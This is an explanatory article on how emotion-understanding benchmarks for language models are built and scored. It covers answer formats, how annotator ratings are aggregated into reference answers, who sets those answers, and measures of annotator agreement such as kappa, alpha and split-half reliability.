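# Benchmarks for emotion understanding in language models: how emotion labels, intensity predictions and valence-arousal-dominance ratings are scored

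## What emotion benchmarks ask a model to do

An emotion benchmark is a standard test of how well a computer program recognises emotion in writing. It contains texts, such as social media posts, product reviews or diary entries, a question about the emotion in each text, and the labels or ratings that people, called annotators, gave in answer. A language model (the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) receives the same texts and questions, and a formula compares its answers with the human ones. Each text with its question is called an item. The answer counted as correct is the reference answer, which usually combines the judgments of several annotators.

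Emotion benchmarks are older than ChatGPT. In 2007 SemEval, a recurring language-processing competition, provided 1,250 news headlines, each scored from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists that collection among fifteen datasets, which cover from four to 251 emotions. The datasets in use today also differ in the type of answer they require.

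### One message, three kinds of answer

Suppose a tenant writes to a friend: "My landlord let himself into my flat again while I was at work. I have asked him three times to stop." A benchmark could require a model to give emotion labels, which are a yes or no for each emotion on a list. It could also require intensities, which are numbers for the strength of each emotion, or valence-arousal-dominance (VAD) ratings, which place the feeling on three scales: valence (from unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (from calm to excited) and dominance (from powerless to in control). The answers below are invented but plausible.

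| Format | Answer for the tenant's message | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels | Anger and fear: yes. Disgust, sadness, surprise and joy: no | Which of the listed emotions are present | How strong each one is |
| Intensity, 0 to 10 | Anger 8, fear 4, disgust 3, sadness 2, surprise 1, joy 0 | The strength of each listed emotion | Any feeling that is not on the list |
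| VAD, 1 to 9 | Valence 2, arousal 7, dominance 3 | A position for any feeling, with or without a name | The names, and the parts of a mixed feeling |

A multi-label scheme, which lets a text carry several emotions at once, can record that the tenant is both angry and uneasy, but not how angry. For *BRIGHTER*, a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) gave annotators "Why is the internet so slow today?!" as an example of anger. That complaint and the tenant's message would get the same anger label. A yes-or-no label also hides the cut-off that somebody had to choose. In the table, fear at 4 became a yes and disgust at 3 became a no.

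Intensity scores distinguish the slow internet from the intruding landlord, but they still cover only the emotions on the list. If the tenant mostly feels humiliated, there is no score for that. VAD ratings don't need a list, but they describe the whole text with just three numbers. If a parent writes about a child's wedding with equal joy and sadness, the text may be rated near the middle of the valence scale, as would a neutral text such as a bus timetable.

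Dominance matters most for telling anger from fear. The tenant might follow up with "I'm changing the locks tonight and he can pay for it" or with "I lie awake listening for his key." Both messages are unpleasant and agitated, so both might get a valence of 2 and an arousal of 7, but the first might get a dominance of 7 and the second a 2. In a benchmark without the dominance scale, the two messages would have the same ratings.

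Arousal differs from intensity, because someone can be intensely sad and barely moving, but the two are easy to confuse. Some papers describe arousal as the intensity of an emotion, including *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), a paper on emotion in images. Yet its own example places sadness at -0.896 for valence, -0.424 for arousal and -0.672 for dominance, on scales where negative values mean unpleasant, calm and powerless.

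The rating scales also need reference points, because people don't already agree on what a 2 for arousal means. For *EmoBank*, a set of about 10,000 English sentences with VAD ratings from 1 to 5, Buechel and Hahn (2022) told annotators to give a writer who feels much as usual a 3 on every scale. Low arousal was for someone specifically relaxed, as in the bath, and low dominance was for someone specifically powerless, as when tied up.

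### The theories behind the formats

The emotions that benchmarks ask models to label or rate for intensity come mostly from the theory of basic emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman once thought that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant captured the differences among emotions, but he abandoned the idea after finding facial expressions that people in very different cultures seemed to recognise. *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) presents anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise as separate states that evolution shaped for recurring tasks in life. It treats each as a family of related states. The anger family alone had more than 60 facial expressions, which varied but shared a common core. The psychologist Robert Plutchik proposed eight basic emotions in opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise.

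Benchmark builders adopted these lists. BRIGHTER, for example, uses Ekman's six emotions. But Ekman's strongest evidence came from faces, and he saw no reason to expect everyday language to match his emotion families perfectly. A benchmark that labels text with these six emotions therefore relies on his theory for more than he claimed.

The other tradition treats emotions as positions in a continuous space. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) arranged feelings in a circle, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180. In this model, excitement combines pleasure and arousal, while distress combines displeasure and arousal. Two coordinates are enough to place any point on the circle.

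The third coordinate, dominance, comes from work by Albert Mehrabian and James Russell, who in 1974 measured how people responded to everyday settings. Pleasure accounted for 27 percent of the variation in responses, arousal for 23 percent and dominance for 14 percent, and the three scales were largely independent. Mehrabian and Russell placed anger and boldness at the dominant end, and fear and loneliness at the submissive end. Researchers still disagree about whether dominance belongs in the basic description of a feeling. In *The Structure of Current Affect*, Barrett and Russell (1999) argued that two dimensions are enough, and that dominance can be treated as part of how a person interprets things. Some benchmarks include dominance, but others leave it out.

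Two other accounts cast doubt on whether there is a fixed list of emotions to recognise. According to appraisal theories, an emotion arises from a person's evaluation of an event, so the same event can produce different emotions in different people. According to the theory of constructed emotion, which *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* summarises, the brain makes emotions out of bodily sensations, the surroundings and concepts learned from experience and culture.

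These objections weaken text benchmarks less than they may seem to. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, regards much of the basic emotions theory as discredited or in doubt, especially the fixed link between emotions and faces, but still defends using categories for some work on language. People describe their feelings with words such as "joy" and "guilt", and a researcher can study how they do so without believing that these words mark natural boundaries between emotions. However, the researcher can't then treat the six labels as a complete list of feelings.

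### Whose emotion?

The question "What emotion is in this text?" can mean at least three things. Perceived emotion is what readers think the writer, or a character in the text, feels. Felt emotion is what that person reports feeling. Evoked emotion is what the text makes a reader feel.

Buechel and Hahn use a football headline, "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", to distinguish the writer's emotion from the reader's. The same headline can illustrate the difference between felt, perceived and evoked emotion if we suppose that the reporter supports France and was miserable while writing it. The felt emotion is then sadness. Readers perceive no emotion in the headline because it looks like ordinary news. The evoked emotion depends on the reader, since the result delights people in Rome and saddens people in Paris. A model that answers "neutral" is therefore right only about the perceived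 emotion.

Benchmarks differ on which of these they want:

- **Perceived.** Muhammad and colleagues define their target as "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt".
- **Felt.** SemEval-2026 Task 2 uses self-reports. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, one of the competing teams, describe texts by US service-industry workers who answered "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and arousal from 0 to 2. The task has no dominance scale.
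- **Evoked.** The reader ratings in EmoBank concern the reaction to a sentence. A second set of ratings, for the writer's emotion, covers the same sentences and is a case of perceived emotion.

EmoBank's reader ratings are annotators' forecasts of the emotion a text would evoke, because annotators had to imagine how people in general would react and set aside their own opinions and experiences. The forecast for the football headline could be in the middle of the valence scale, although few Italian or French readers would feel neutral.

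Self-reports have weaknesses too. People do not always know what they feel, and Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that some participants in Task 2 gave the same ratings for every entry. A writer's feelings may also barely show in the text. This is less of a problem in Task 2 because 48 percent of the training texts are just lists of feeling words. Shu and colleagues instead took self-reports from more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their feelings. They hid the emotion words and asked models to fill them in.

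*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own emotion labels with labels from other people and five language models. In the study, 123 social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and ticked the emotions they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". The study measured agreement with the writers' labels using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every emotion equal weight. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the models scored 0.40.

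Those scores are low, though with 28 options some mismatches must come from people choosing different words for much the same feeling. The writers also reported what their posts expressed, which is closer to what they meant to convey than to what they felt. Even so, the gap is wide enough that strangers' labels are a poor substitute for the writer's own. Most text benchmarks still rely on strangers, and Mohammad points out that their labels usually capture perceived emotion, whatever the project's stated aim.

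### The parts of a benchmark and the people who use it

Every emotion benchmark has five parts: the texts, the question, the reference answers, the prompt (the exact wording the model receives) and the metric (the formula that turns answers into a score). One English item from BRIGHTER shows how these parts are used together.

In one example, the model has to decide whether anger is present in the line "Either way that idiot is gone." The line comes from personal writing. At least five annotators rated each English text, and their combined ratings give the reference answer, which is yes for this line. One version of the prompt tells the model to analyse the text for the presence of anger, explain its reasoning briefly and finish with "Answer:" and a yes or no. In the main tests, eight solved examples came before the question. The model does the same for the other emotions, and its answers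 are scored by macro-F1. For intensity, the model instead gives a number from 0 (none) to 3 (high), and the score is a correlation between its numbers and the reference ones.

A benchmark's prompts do not always match what it is meant to measure. Muhammad and colleagues want the model to identify perceived emotion, but their prompts ask only whether an emotion is present or whether the text conveys it. The model has to infer from the examples, if it can, whose emotion to label.

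*SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its texts from reviews, company reports and political posts. In the simplest version of the task, a model rates the valence and arousal expressed towards one thing the text mentions, such as the food in a restaurant review, each from 1 to 9. The reference answer is the average of five annotators' ratings. The metric measures the distance between predicted and reference values, so a lower score is better. Competitors could write their own prompts or train a model further on the task's data, so the results compare whole systems, and a good result may be due as much to the training as to the underlying model.

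Researchers use the scores most directly. Task 3 drew more than 400 participants and 112 final submissions from 44 teams, all ranked by the metric. Hryhoryeva and colleagues chose which versions of their system to enter in Task 2 using scores on a development set, which is data set aside for trying things out. Dataset builders use scores to find languages that models handle badly. Scores also help researchers judge whether a model can take over the labelling that people now do.

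Mohammad lists uses of emotion recognition in public health research, product reviews, literary studies and government, along with military and intelligence uses that he calls especially controversial. Shu and colleagues mention depression screening and chatbots that respond to a user's mood. In many of these settings a mistake affects a particular person, and Muhammad and colleagues warn against using systems built on their data for critical decisions about individuals, for example in health care without expert supervision.

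Mohammad says that people who use ready-made emotion systems often have one task in mind and wrongly assume the system was built for it. For example, a clinic that wants to know how its patients feel might choose the model with the best English score on BRIGHTER, but that score measures how closely a model matches annotators' judgments of the emotions in strangers' Reddit posts.

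## How human ratings are turned into reference answers

Annotators often disagree, so benchmark builders need a rule for combining several people's ratings into one reference answer. The choice of rule can determine whether "fear" counts as a right answer for the same set of ratings. BRIGHTER is a useful example because Muhammad and colleagues published both their rules and the individual ratings.

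### Where BRIGHTER's ratings come from

BRIGHTER consists of 28 datasets, one per language, and their texts come from very different sources. The English texts come from Reddit, the Latin American Spanish ones from YouTube comments and the Chinese ones from the social network Weibo. The Algerian Arabic texts are sentences from a translated novel, and the Yoruba texts are news. For Hindi and Marathi, annotators wrote emotional sentences on set topics such as family, and the builders added a few hundred sentences from ChatGPT.

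The number of annotators also varies by language. For English, 122 people worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 5 to 30 of them rated each text. Such websites have few speakers of many African languages, so Muhammad and colleagues recruited fluent speakers directly. In Igbo, Swahili and isiZulu, the same three people rated every text. Two people rated each Tatar text.

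All annotators selected every emotion they perceived in a text and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. Emotions they did not perceive count as 0.

### From ratings to labels

The simplest rule is majority vote, which marks an emotion as present if more than half of the annotators chose it. With five annotators, that takes at least three votes. The rule doesn't account for how strong the emotion seemed to those who noticed it.

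BRIGHTER's rule takes strength into account. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rate it above 0 and the mean of all the ratings is above 0.5. The table shows four possible sets of ratings from five people for the fear in the tenant's message about the landlord.

| Ratings for fear | People who saw fear | Mean | Majority vote | BRIGHTER's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.6 | Absent | Present |
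| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 | Absent | Absent |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 0.6 | Absent | Absent |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.6 | Present | Present |

In each of the first two rows, two people saw fear. The rows differ only in that one person rated it 2 instead of 1, but this changes whether a model that answers "yes" is right. In the third row, the mean is high enough, but the label is absent because only one person saw fear.

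In other words, the ratings must add up to more than half the number of annotators. Any emotion that a majority of annotators report will pass, since each of them gives it at least one point. An emotion that only a minority report can also pass if their ratings are high. With 30 annotators, six ratings of 3 are enough, even if the other 24 people give the emotion a 0. This can help, because a few careful readers may notice an emotion that most people miss, but it also gives extra weight to annotators who habitually choose high numbers.

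The rule also works differently across languages because the number of annotators varies. With three annotators, any two votes for an emotion give a mean of at least 0.67, so the rule amounts to a majority vote and the intensity ratings don't affect the label. With two annotators, as in Tatar, both must see the emotion. Positive labels in the Igbo and English data therefore meet slightly different standards.

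Under either rule, an emotion that two of five annotators saw can get the same "absent" label as one that none of them saw. A soft label would keep this difference because it records the share of annotators who chose each answer.

### From ratings to intensities

BRIGHTER has intensity scores only for the ten languages in which at least five people annotated most of the texts. Muhammad and colleagues calculate each score by averaging the ratings and rounding up to a whole number. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure for a competition that used the data.

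Rounding the mean rating up to the next whole number makes emotions look stronger than the annotators found them. If four people rate a tenant's anger as 2 and one rates it as 3, the mean is 2.2, which rounds up to a reference answer of 3. A model that answers 2 agrees with four of the five annotators but is still one point away from the reference answer.

According to the formula in their appendix, Muhammad and colleagues divide the sum of the ratings by the total number of annotators, including those who saw no emotion. The ratings 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 therefore have a mean of 0.6. The main text is less clear because it describes averaging "the selected intensity scores", which could mean leaving out the zeros. That would give a mean of 1.5 and a reference answer of 2.

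The same formula rounds down, so 0.6 becomes 0, 2.8 becomes 2, and only a unanimous 3 stays a 3. The tenant's message would then have fear as a label but a fear intensity of 0. The builders more likely rounded up, since that avoids the contradiction and both papers describe rounding up in words. Anyone who relies on the scores can check by recomputing them from the individual ratings.

### Rating scales and best-worst scaling

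For valence, arousal and dominance, builders often keep the plain average, decimals included, as in SemEval-2026 Task 3.

The reliability of an average depends on the individual ratings, and people use rating scales differently. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, lists four problems. One annotator may give a word a 7 where another gives it a 5. The same annotator may give a word a 7 in the morning and a 6 in the afternoon. Some annotators favour one part of the scale, such as the middle. Because the scale has fixed steps, an annotator who finds one word slightly more pleasant than another may have to give both a 7.

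Mohammad's alternative is best-worst scaling, a method that the researcher Jordan Louviere developed for measuring preferences. Annotators compare items instead of rating them. For valence, an annotator might see these four words:

> banquet, nervous, lazy, funeral

The first question is "Which of the four words below is associated with the MOST happiness", followed by similar terms such as pleasure and hopefulness. For the second question, the annotator picks the word associated with the least. Suppose the four words are "banquet", "funeral", "nervous" and "lazy", and the annotator picks "banquet" as the most and "funeral" as the least. These two answers give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except "nervous" and "lazy".

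After many such questions, each word gets a score:

**score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown**

If annotators see a word 48 times and choose it as best 30 times and as worst 6 times, its score is (30 − 6) ÷ 48 = 0.5. Scores run from −1, for a word always chosen as worst, to 1, for a word always chosen as best.

Mohammad used this method to build the NRC VAD Lexicon, a list of English words with scores for valence, arousal and dominance. (NRC is the National Research Council Canada, where he works.) The first version, from 2018, took its 20,007 terms from older word lists, a thesaurus and tweets. A program arranged them into 40,014 sets of four, with each word in eight sets. At least six people judged each set on each scale, so each word received at least 48 judgments per scale. About a thousand people did the judging for each scale. Mohammad then converted the scores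 to run from 0 to 1. "Love" scored 1.000 for valence and "nightmare" scored 0.005. "Siesta" scored 0.046 for arousal, and "leadership" scored 0.983 for dominance.

Some of the scores differ greatly between word lists, possibly because of the rating method. Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues had earlier collected ratings of 13,915 of the same words on a nine-point scale. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81 for valence, 0.62 for arousal and only 0.33 for dominance. A model that matched one list's dominance scores perfectly would do badly on the other's.

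Mohammad suspects that Warriner's annotators did not fully separate dominance from valence, because the two scales had a correlation of 0.72 in their ratings, compared with 0.49 in his. That is plausible, but the two projects also used different annotators, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap is due to the method.

Best-worst scaling also works for whole texts. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) describes a competition that used tweets scored this way for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The scores amount to a ranking of the tweets by intensity.

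Unlike a rating on a scale, a score from a ranking depends on the other items in the list. In a collection of tweets that express only mild irritation, the angriest one could still score close to 1, and readers couldn't tell from the score that none of the tweets was very angry. The dependence on other items also makes new ones awkward to add, because annotators have to compare them with the old ones to put them on the same scale.

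*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 common phrases to the lexicon, bringing it to 55,001 terms. Instead of using best-worst scaling for the new terms, Mohammad asked for nine ratings of each on a scale from −3 to 3 and told raters to choose what "most English speakers will agree with". He then averaged the ratings and converted the result to a scale from −1 to 1.

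The lexicon therefore mixes two kinds of measurement. A new phrase with a valence of 0.5 had an average rating of 1.5, between slightly and moderately positive. An old word has the same score if people chose it as the most positive of four terms far more often than as the least positive. The two may not be equally pleasant, so a test that uses the lexicon as its answer key should ideally report results for old and new terms separately.

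The extension also weakens the case against rating scales. Split-half reliability, which estimates how closely a repeat of the annotation would match the original, was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the new ratings, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 for the best-worst scores. The two sets of scores cover different terms, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but rating scales can evidently give very stable averages.

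Mohammad cautions that the scores represent common perceptions among the annotators, not "correct" answers. About 95 percent of the annotators lived in the United States. He also recommends the scores as a reference for testing automatic methods. The two positions are consistent if the test measures how well a program predicts common perceptions.

### Who should set the answers?

BRIGHTER's target is what most people think the speaker felt, so the typical answer is right by definition. A crowd's answer is harder to defend as the reference in a test of skill, because most people could be wrong.

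SECEU (Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding) tests skill at understanding emotions, using reference answers drawn from many people's ratings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, wrote 40 short stories and listed four plausible emotions for each. They asked 541 university students to divide ten points among the four emotions, and used the students' average as the reference answer. In one story, a model plane falls from the sky after a minute, and its maker then finds a part she could improve. The reference answer for her feelings is 3.56 points for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated.

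Wang and colleagues assume that groups have collective knowledge about emotion, so individual errors cancel out in the average. To check this, they gave the test to three people known for high emotional intelligence. Each came closer to the students' average than at least 73 percent of the students did. This is some evidence that the average is a reasonable reference answer, though three people is a small sample.

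Averaging pulls the reference answers towards the middle. If half the students gave all ten points to relief and half gave all ten to guilt, the reference answer would be five points each, which no student chose. A model can then score well by spreading its points across the emotions, without any insight into which ones apply.

A model that ignored the story and gave every emotion 2.5 points would beat the average student on at least the two items that Wang and colleagues print. Its distance from the reference answer, where smaller is better, would be 1.69 on the model plane item and 1.12 on the item about a woman with a tumour that is unlikely to be cured. The students' average distance was 2.79 over the whole test and at least 2.19 on every item.

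In *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) makes a different objection. He suggests that using a crowd average as the reference caps what a test can measure near the human average. A reader who understands a scene better than the crowd will lose points for answering differently. As evidence, he cites two models' scores on SECEU, where the average person scores 100. Curie, an early and fairly weak OpenAI model, scored 102, and the much more capable GPT-3.5-turbo scored 103.

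Paech therefore set the answers for EQ-Bench himself. The test has 60 questions about tense dialogues written by GPT-4, and in each one a model rates four possible emotions of one character. Curie scored 9 on this test and a version of GPT-3.5 scored 49, a wide gap. But Paech had also made the scenes more complex, chosen emotions that were easier to tell apart and dropped the requirement that the points add up to ten. Any of these changes could have widened the gap, so the result doesn't show that the crowd's answers had kept it narrow.

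No second annotator checked Paech's answers. In one dialogue, Cecilia tells Brandon, a critic, that he treats art like a body on an autopsy table. The reference answer gives Brandon 5 for dismissive, 4 for confident, 1 for offended and 0 for empathetic. Someone else might reasonably think the remark hurt him and give "offended" a 3. Because only one person set the scores, there is no spread of ratings to show how common that reading is.

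Paech acknowledges the limitation and points to his results, which rank models in roughly the order people expected. His scores also correlate at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These results make it unlikely that the answers are badly wrong overall, but they can't show that Brandon should get a 1 for "offended". Paech expected differences of interpretation to account for more of the variation in scores as models improved. At that point the author's own answers limit scores, because a model can't improve its score by reading a scene better than he did.

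A compromise is to have several people agree on each answer. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 400 multiple-choice questions. The paper's own authors wrote and answered the questions, though the test is sometimes mistaken for one with expert answers. For the 200 questions about what somebody feels and why, one author wrote the scenario and the answer, and others reviewed it until four people agreed. For the 200 about what to do or say, four people each divided one point among the options in steps of a quarter, and the option with the highest average became the answer. If two options came out equally good, the team rewrote one of them.

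One EmoBench scenario shows why a crowd might not be the best judge. Susan gets a job offer and bursts into tears. Her mother, who doesn't know about the offer, walks in, sees her crying and runs to hug her. Nervousness is a better answer for what the mother feels, but the language models usually chose delight. If most people made the same mistake and their answer became the reference, nervousness would be scored as wrong.

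A check by four colleagues is better than none, but they worked on the same project and may have shared assumptions. The comparison with humans doesn't test their answers independently either, because Sabour and colleagues only admitted volunteers who got all six screening questions right. People who disagreed with the authors' answers were therefore less likely to take part.

Psychologists have had this argument for longer, about tests for people. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso and colleagues describe how scoring changed on the best-known ability test of emotional intelligence. They first argued for using the general public's answers, but switched to recommending those of experts who worked separately after critics objected that the public might not recognise unusual skill. An option chosen by 81 percent of the experts was worth 0.81 points.

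Other researchers took the answers from a theory of how events cause emotions, but no theory is accepted by everyone or fits the evidence perfectly. Another idea was to ask the person who felt the emotion. That works for only some questions, and some people react in unusual ways.

For the 2025 version of the test, eight psychologists with published research in the field received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the evidence on each part of the test. They discussed the questions before deciding on the answers, and the developers removed questions the psychologists could not agree on. This is the most careful of the four procedures, and probably the most expensive. It also limits the test to situations where experts can agree on an answer, which may exclude many emotional situations, perhaps including Brandon's.

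## How far human annotators agree

A reference answer doesn't show how much its annotators disagreed. Dataset builders report agreement separately, usually as one or two numbers. These numbers depend on the formula as well as the annotators, and not all formulas measure the same thing.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts on which two annotators give the same answer. It is misleading for rare emotions. Suppose two annotators read 100 texts and each marks fear in five, three of them the same. They also both leave 93 texts unmarked, so they agree on 96 percent. But if each had picked five texts at random, they would still have agreed on about 90 percent, because both would have left most texts unmarked.

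Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

The expected agreement depends on how often each annotator uses the label. Here, both would say yes by chance on 0.05 × 0.05 of the texts and no on 0.95 × 0.95, which adds up to 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

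If the two annotators had each marked 50 texts and still agreed on 96 percent, kappa would be 0.92. When an emotion is rare, a single text can change kappa substantially. If both annotators had marked two of the same texts instead of three, kappa would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)**

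In the fear example, alpha is also 0.58. The two measures can differ slightly because kappa uses each annotator's own rate of saying yes, while alpha pools the rates. Alpha suits emotion datasets better because it can be calculated for any number of annotators, even when some of them skipped texts.

Researchers still disagree about how to correct for chance. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) compare several corrections, including AC1, which tends to stay high when a label is rare. The two annotators above would score 0.96 on AC1 instead of 0.58, but two people who picked their five texts at random would also score about 0.90. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main measure in advance and to publish the raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside it.

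### Several labels, and ratings on a scale

Kappa assumes that each annotator gives one answer per text, but in a multi-label scheme annotators can partly agree. Suppose one person ticks anger and fear for the tenant's message about the landlord, and another ticks only anger. They disagree if only identical sets count as agreement, but their agreement is one half if we divide the number of labels they share by the number that either of them ticked.

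We could also compare their yes-or-no answers for every emotion on the list. With Ekman's six emotions, they agree on five, or 83 percent. With 27 emotions, they agree on 26, or 96 percent, although their readings of the message haven't changed. Menzner and Leidner illustrate the problem with the drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck. People may argue about which it is, but they agree that it isn't any other animal, so adding animals to the list raises their agreement.

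A single agreement figure for all the emotions can also hide low agreement on the rare ones, so separate figures for each emotion are more informative. In the version of alpha that compares every yes-or-no label, an emotion that annotators mark half the time has more than five times the weight of one they mark 5 percent of the time.

When annotators rate on a scale, some disagreements are larger than others. If one person rates fear as 2 and another as 3, they nearly agree, but ordinary kappa treats this the same as a 0 and a 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Alpha can use squared differences, which make the gap between 0 and 3 count nine times as much as the gap between 2 and 3. Correlation is another option, but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that two annotators can correlate perfectly while one always gives higher ratings than the other.

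Reported agreement on EmoBank, the collection of English sentences with VAD ratings, depends on the measure used. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) lists alphas of 0.34 for valence, 0.25 for arousal and 0.22 for dominance. Buechel and Hahn, who built the collection, reported correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between each annotator's ratings and the final averages. Those averages included the annotator's own ratings, which raises the correlations. Five people who rated at random would each correlate at about 0.45 with the average of the five, so the two sets of figures are closer than they look.

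### Why averages are steadier than people

Agreement is how closely individual annotators' answers match, while reliability is how consistent their combined answers would be if the annotation were repeated. Muhammad and colleagues explain that adding annotators tends to raise reliability but not agreement.

Suppose people's ratings of the tenant's anger centre on 8 out of 10, and individual ratings typically differ from that by two points. If the deviations are independent, the average of four ratings will typically be off by one point, and the average of 16 by half a point. The 16 people disagree as much as the four did, but more of their deviations cancel out.

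The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the improvement. If one person's ratings have a reliability of *r*, then for the average of *k* people:

**reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. They collected 13 new ratings of each pair, twice. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, while the averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940. The formula predicted the improvement closely from just two ratings per pair. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, since the first describes the rating process and the second the data that researchers use.

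Averaging can't remove mistakes that people share. If most annotators miss the sarcasm in a text, a second group will probably miss it too, and the two groups' average ratings will agree even though both are wrong.

Few projects can afford to repeat the whole annotation, so many estimate split-half reliability instead. They randomly divide each item's ratings into two halves, average each half and correlate the two sets of averages, repeating this over many random splits. For the new terms in version 2 of the NRC VAD Lexicon, Mohammad did this 1,000 times and obtained reliabilities of 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance. Each term had about eight ratings, so each half had about four.

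BRIGHTER's intensity ratings are classes from 0 to 3, so Muhammad and colleagues used a variant called the split-half class match percentage. They split the ratings in half, derived a class for each item from each half, and calculated how often the two classes matched. The scores were above 60 percent, which they consider high.

That figure is hard to judge because it isn't corrected for chance. If two unrelated sets of answers each gave a 0 for an emotion to 80 percent of the texts, both would give a 0 to 64 percent of them. The description of the method is also inconsistent about what counts as a match. The formula in the appendix requires the same class, but the explanation beneath it also accepts neighbouring classes. In languages with only three annotators, one of the halves is a single person.

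### Whether agreement on words carries over to sentences

The NRC figures are for words and short phrases, while most benchmarks use sentences or longer texts. EmoBank's alphas can't be compared directly with the NRC figures, because the alphas describe individual ratings and the NRC figures describe averaged ratings. If we treat the alphas as the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an average of four EmoBank ratings a reliability of about 0.67 for valence, 0.57 for arousal and 0.53 for dominance. By the same formula, EmoBank would need about 85 ratings per sentence to reach the lexicon's 0.96 for dominance.

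The gap is probably due in part to the range of the items. Words in the lexicon run from "love" to "nightmare", while many sentences from newspapers and travel guides are close to neutral. When items barely differ, small differences between annotators are enough to change their order. Sentences also leave more to interpret, such as irony or mixed feelings.

Agreement on sentences isn't always low, though. Lyngbaek and colleagues list alphas of 0.72 for valence and 0.82 for arousal on a set of Facebook posts rated by only two annotators. The safest course is to measure reliability on a benchmark's own texts.

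Even for words, split-half reliability only shows that another group of annotators following the same instructions would give similar averages. A different annotation method may produce different ones, as the weak agreement between the NRC and Warriner dominance scores showed.

### Different kinds of disagreement

Two datasets with the same alpha can contain very different kinds of disagreement. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined individual annotations from three sources:

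- **The Hemingway text.** Three research assistants read *The Old Man and the Sea* and then labelled 1,677 passages, each about a sentence long. They could give each passage up to three of Plutchik's eight emotions.
- **BRIGHTER.** The English data contain individual ratings for each of 5,655 texts.
- **GoEmotions.** This collection of Reddit comments has 27 emotion labels plus "neutral", and its raw data contain 211,225 annotations from 82 raters.

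Agreement on the Hemingway text was low. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) calculated an alpha for each emotion, ranging from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. Data with alphas this low are unusable by the usual rules of thumb. The three annotators were also fairly similar, as all were women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group.

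Two of the annotators labelled most of the book. They entered the same first label for 42 percent of the passages and shared at least one label on 62 percent. Öhman and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the disagreement over first labels is partial agreement. That is fair, since the label entered first was not necessarily the most important. But sharing any label is also much easier than matching on the first. Two people who each picked two of the eight emotions at random would share at least one 46 percent of the time.

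**Some emotions overlap.** When the first of these annotators chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. When the first chose fear, the other chose anticipation about 1.5 times as often as usual, but each annotator gave both labels to the same passage less often than chance would predict. Fear and anticipation therefore look like alternative readings of the same passage, such as one in which a character waits for danger. A single alpha can't distinguish alternative readings from an overlap such as anger and disgust.

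BRIGHTER's English annotators also reported some pairs of emotions more often than others. Compared with chance, they reported happiness and "social warmth" (both on their original list) together 2.5 times as often, and anger and happiness together only about a fifth as often.

**Some annotators label more broadly than others.** Öhman and colleagues compared 76 GoEmotions raters with other people who had labelled the same texts. The narrowest rater gave 0.24 fewer labels per text than the others did. The broadest gave 1.94 more, but no other rater exceeded 0.71. After allowing for how many labels they gave overall, some raters still tended to combine one pair of emotions, such as anger and annoyance, while keeping another pair apart. If one person ticks anger and disgust and another ticks only anger, the second person hasn't necessarily rejected disgust and may just need stronger evidence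 before adding another label.

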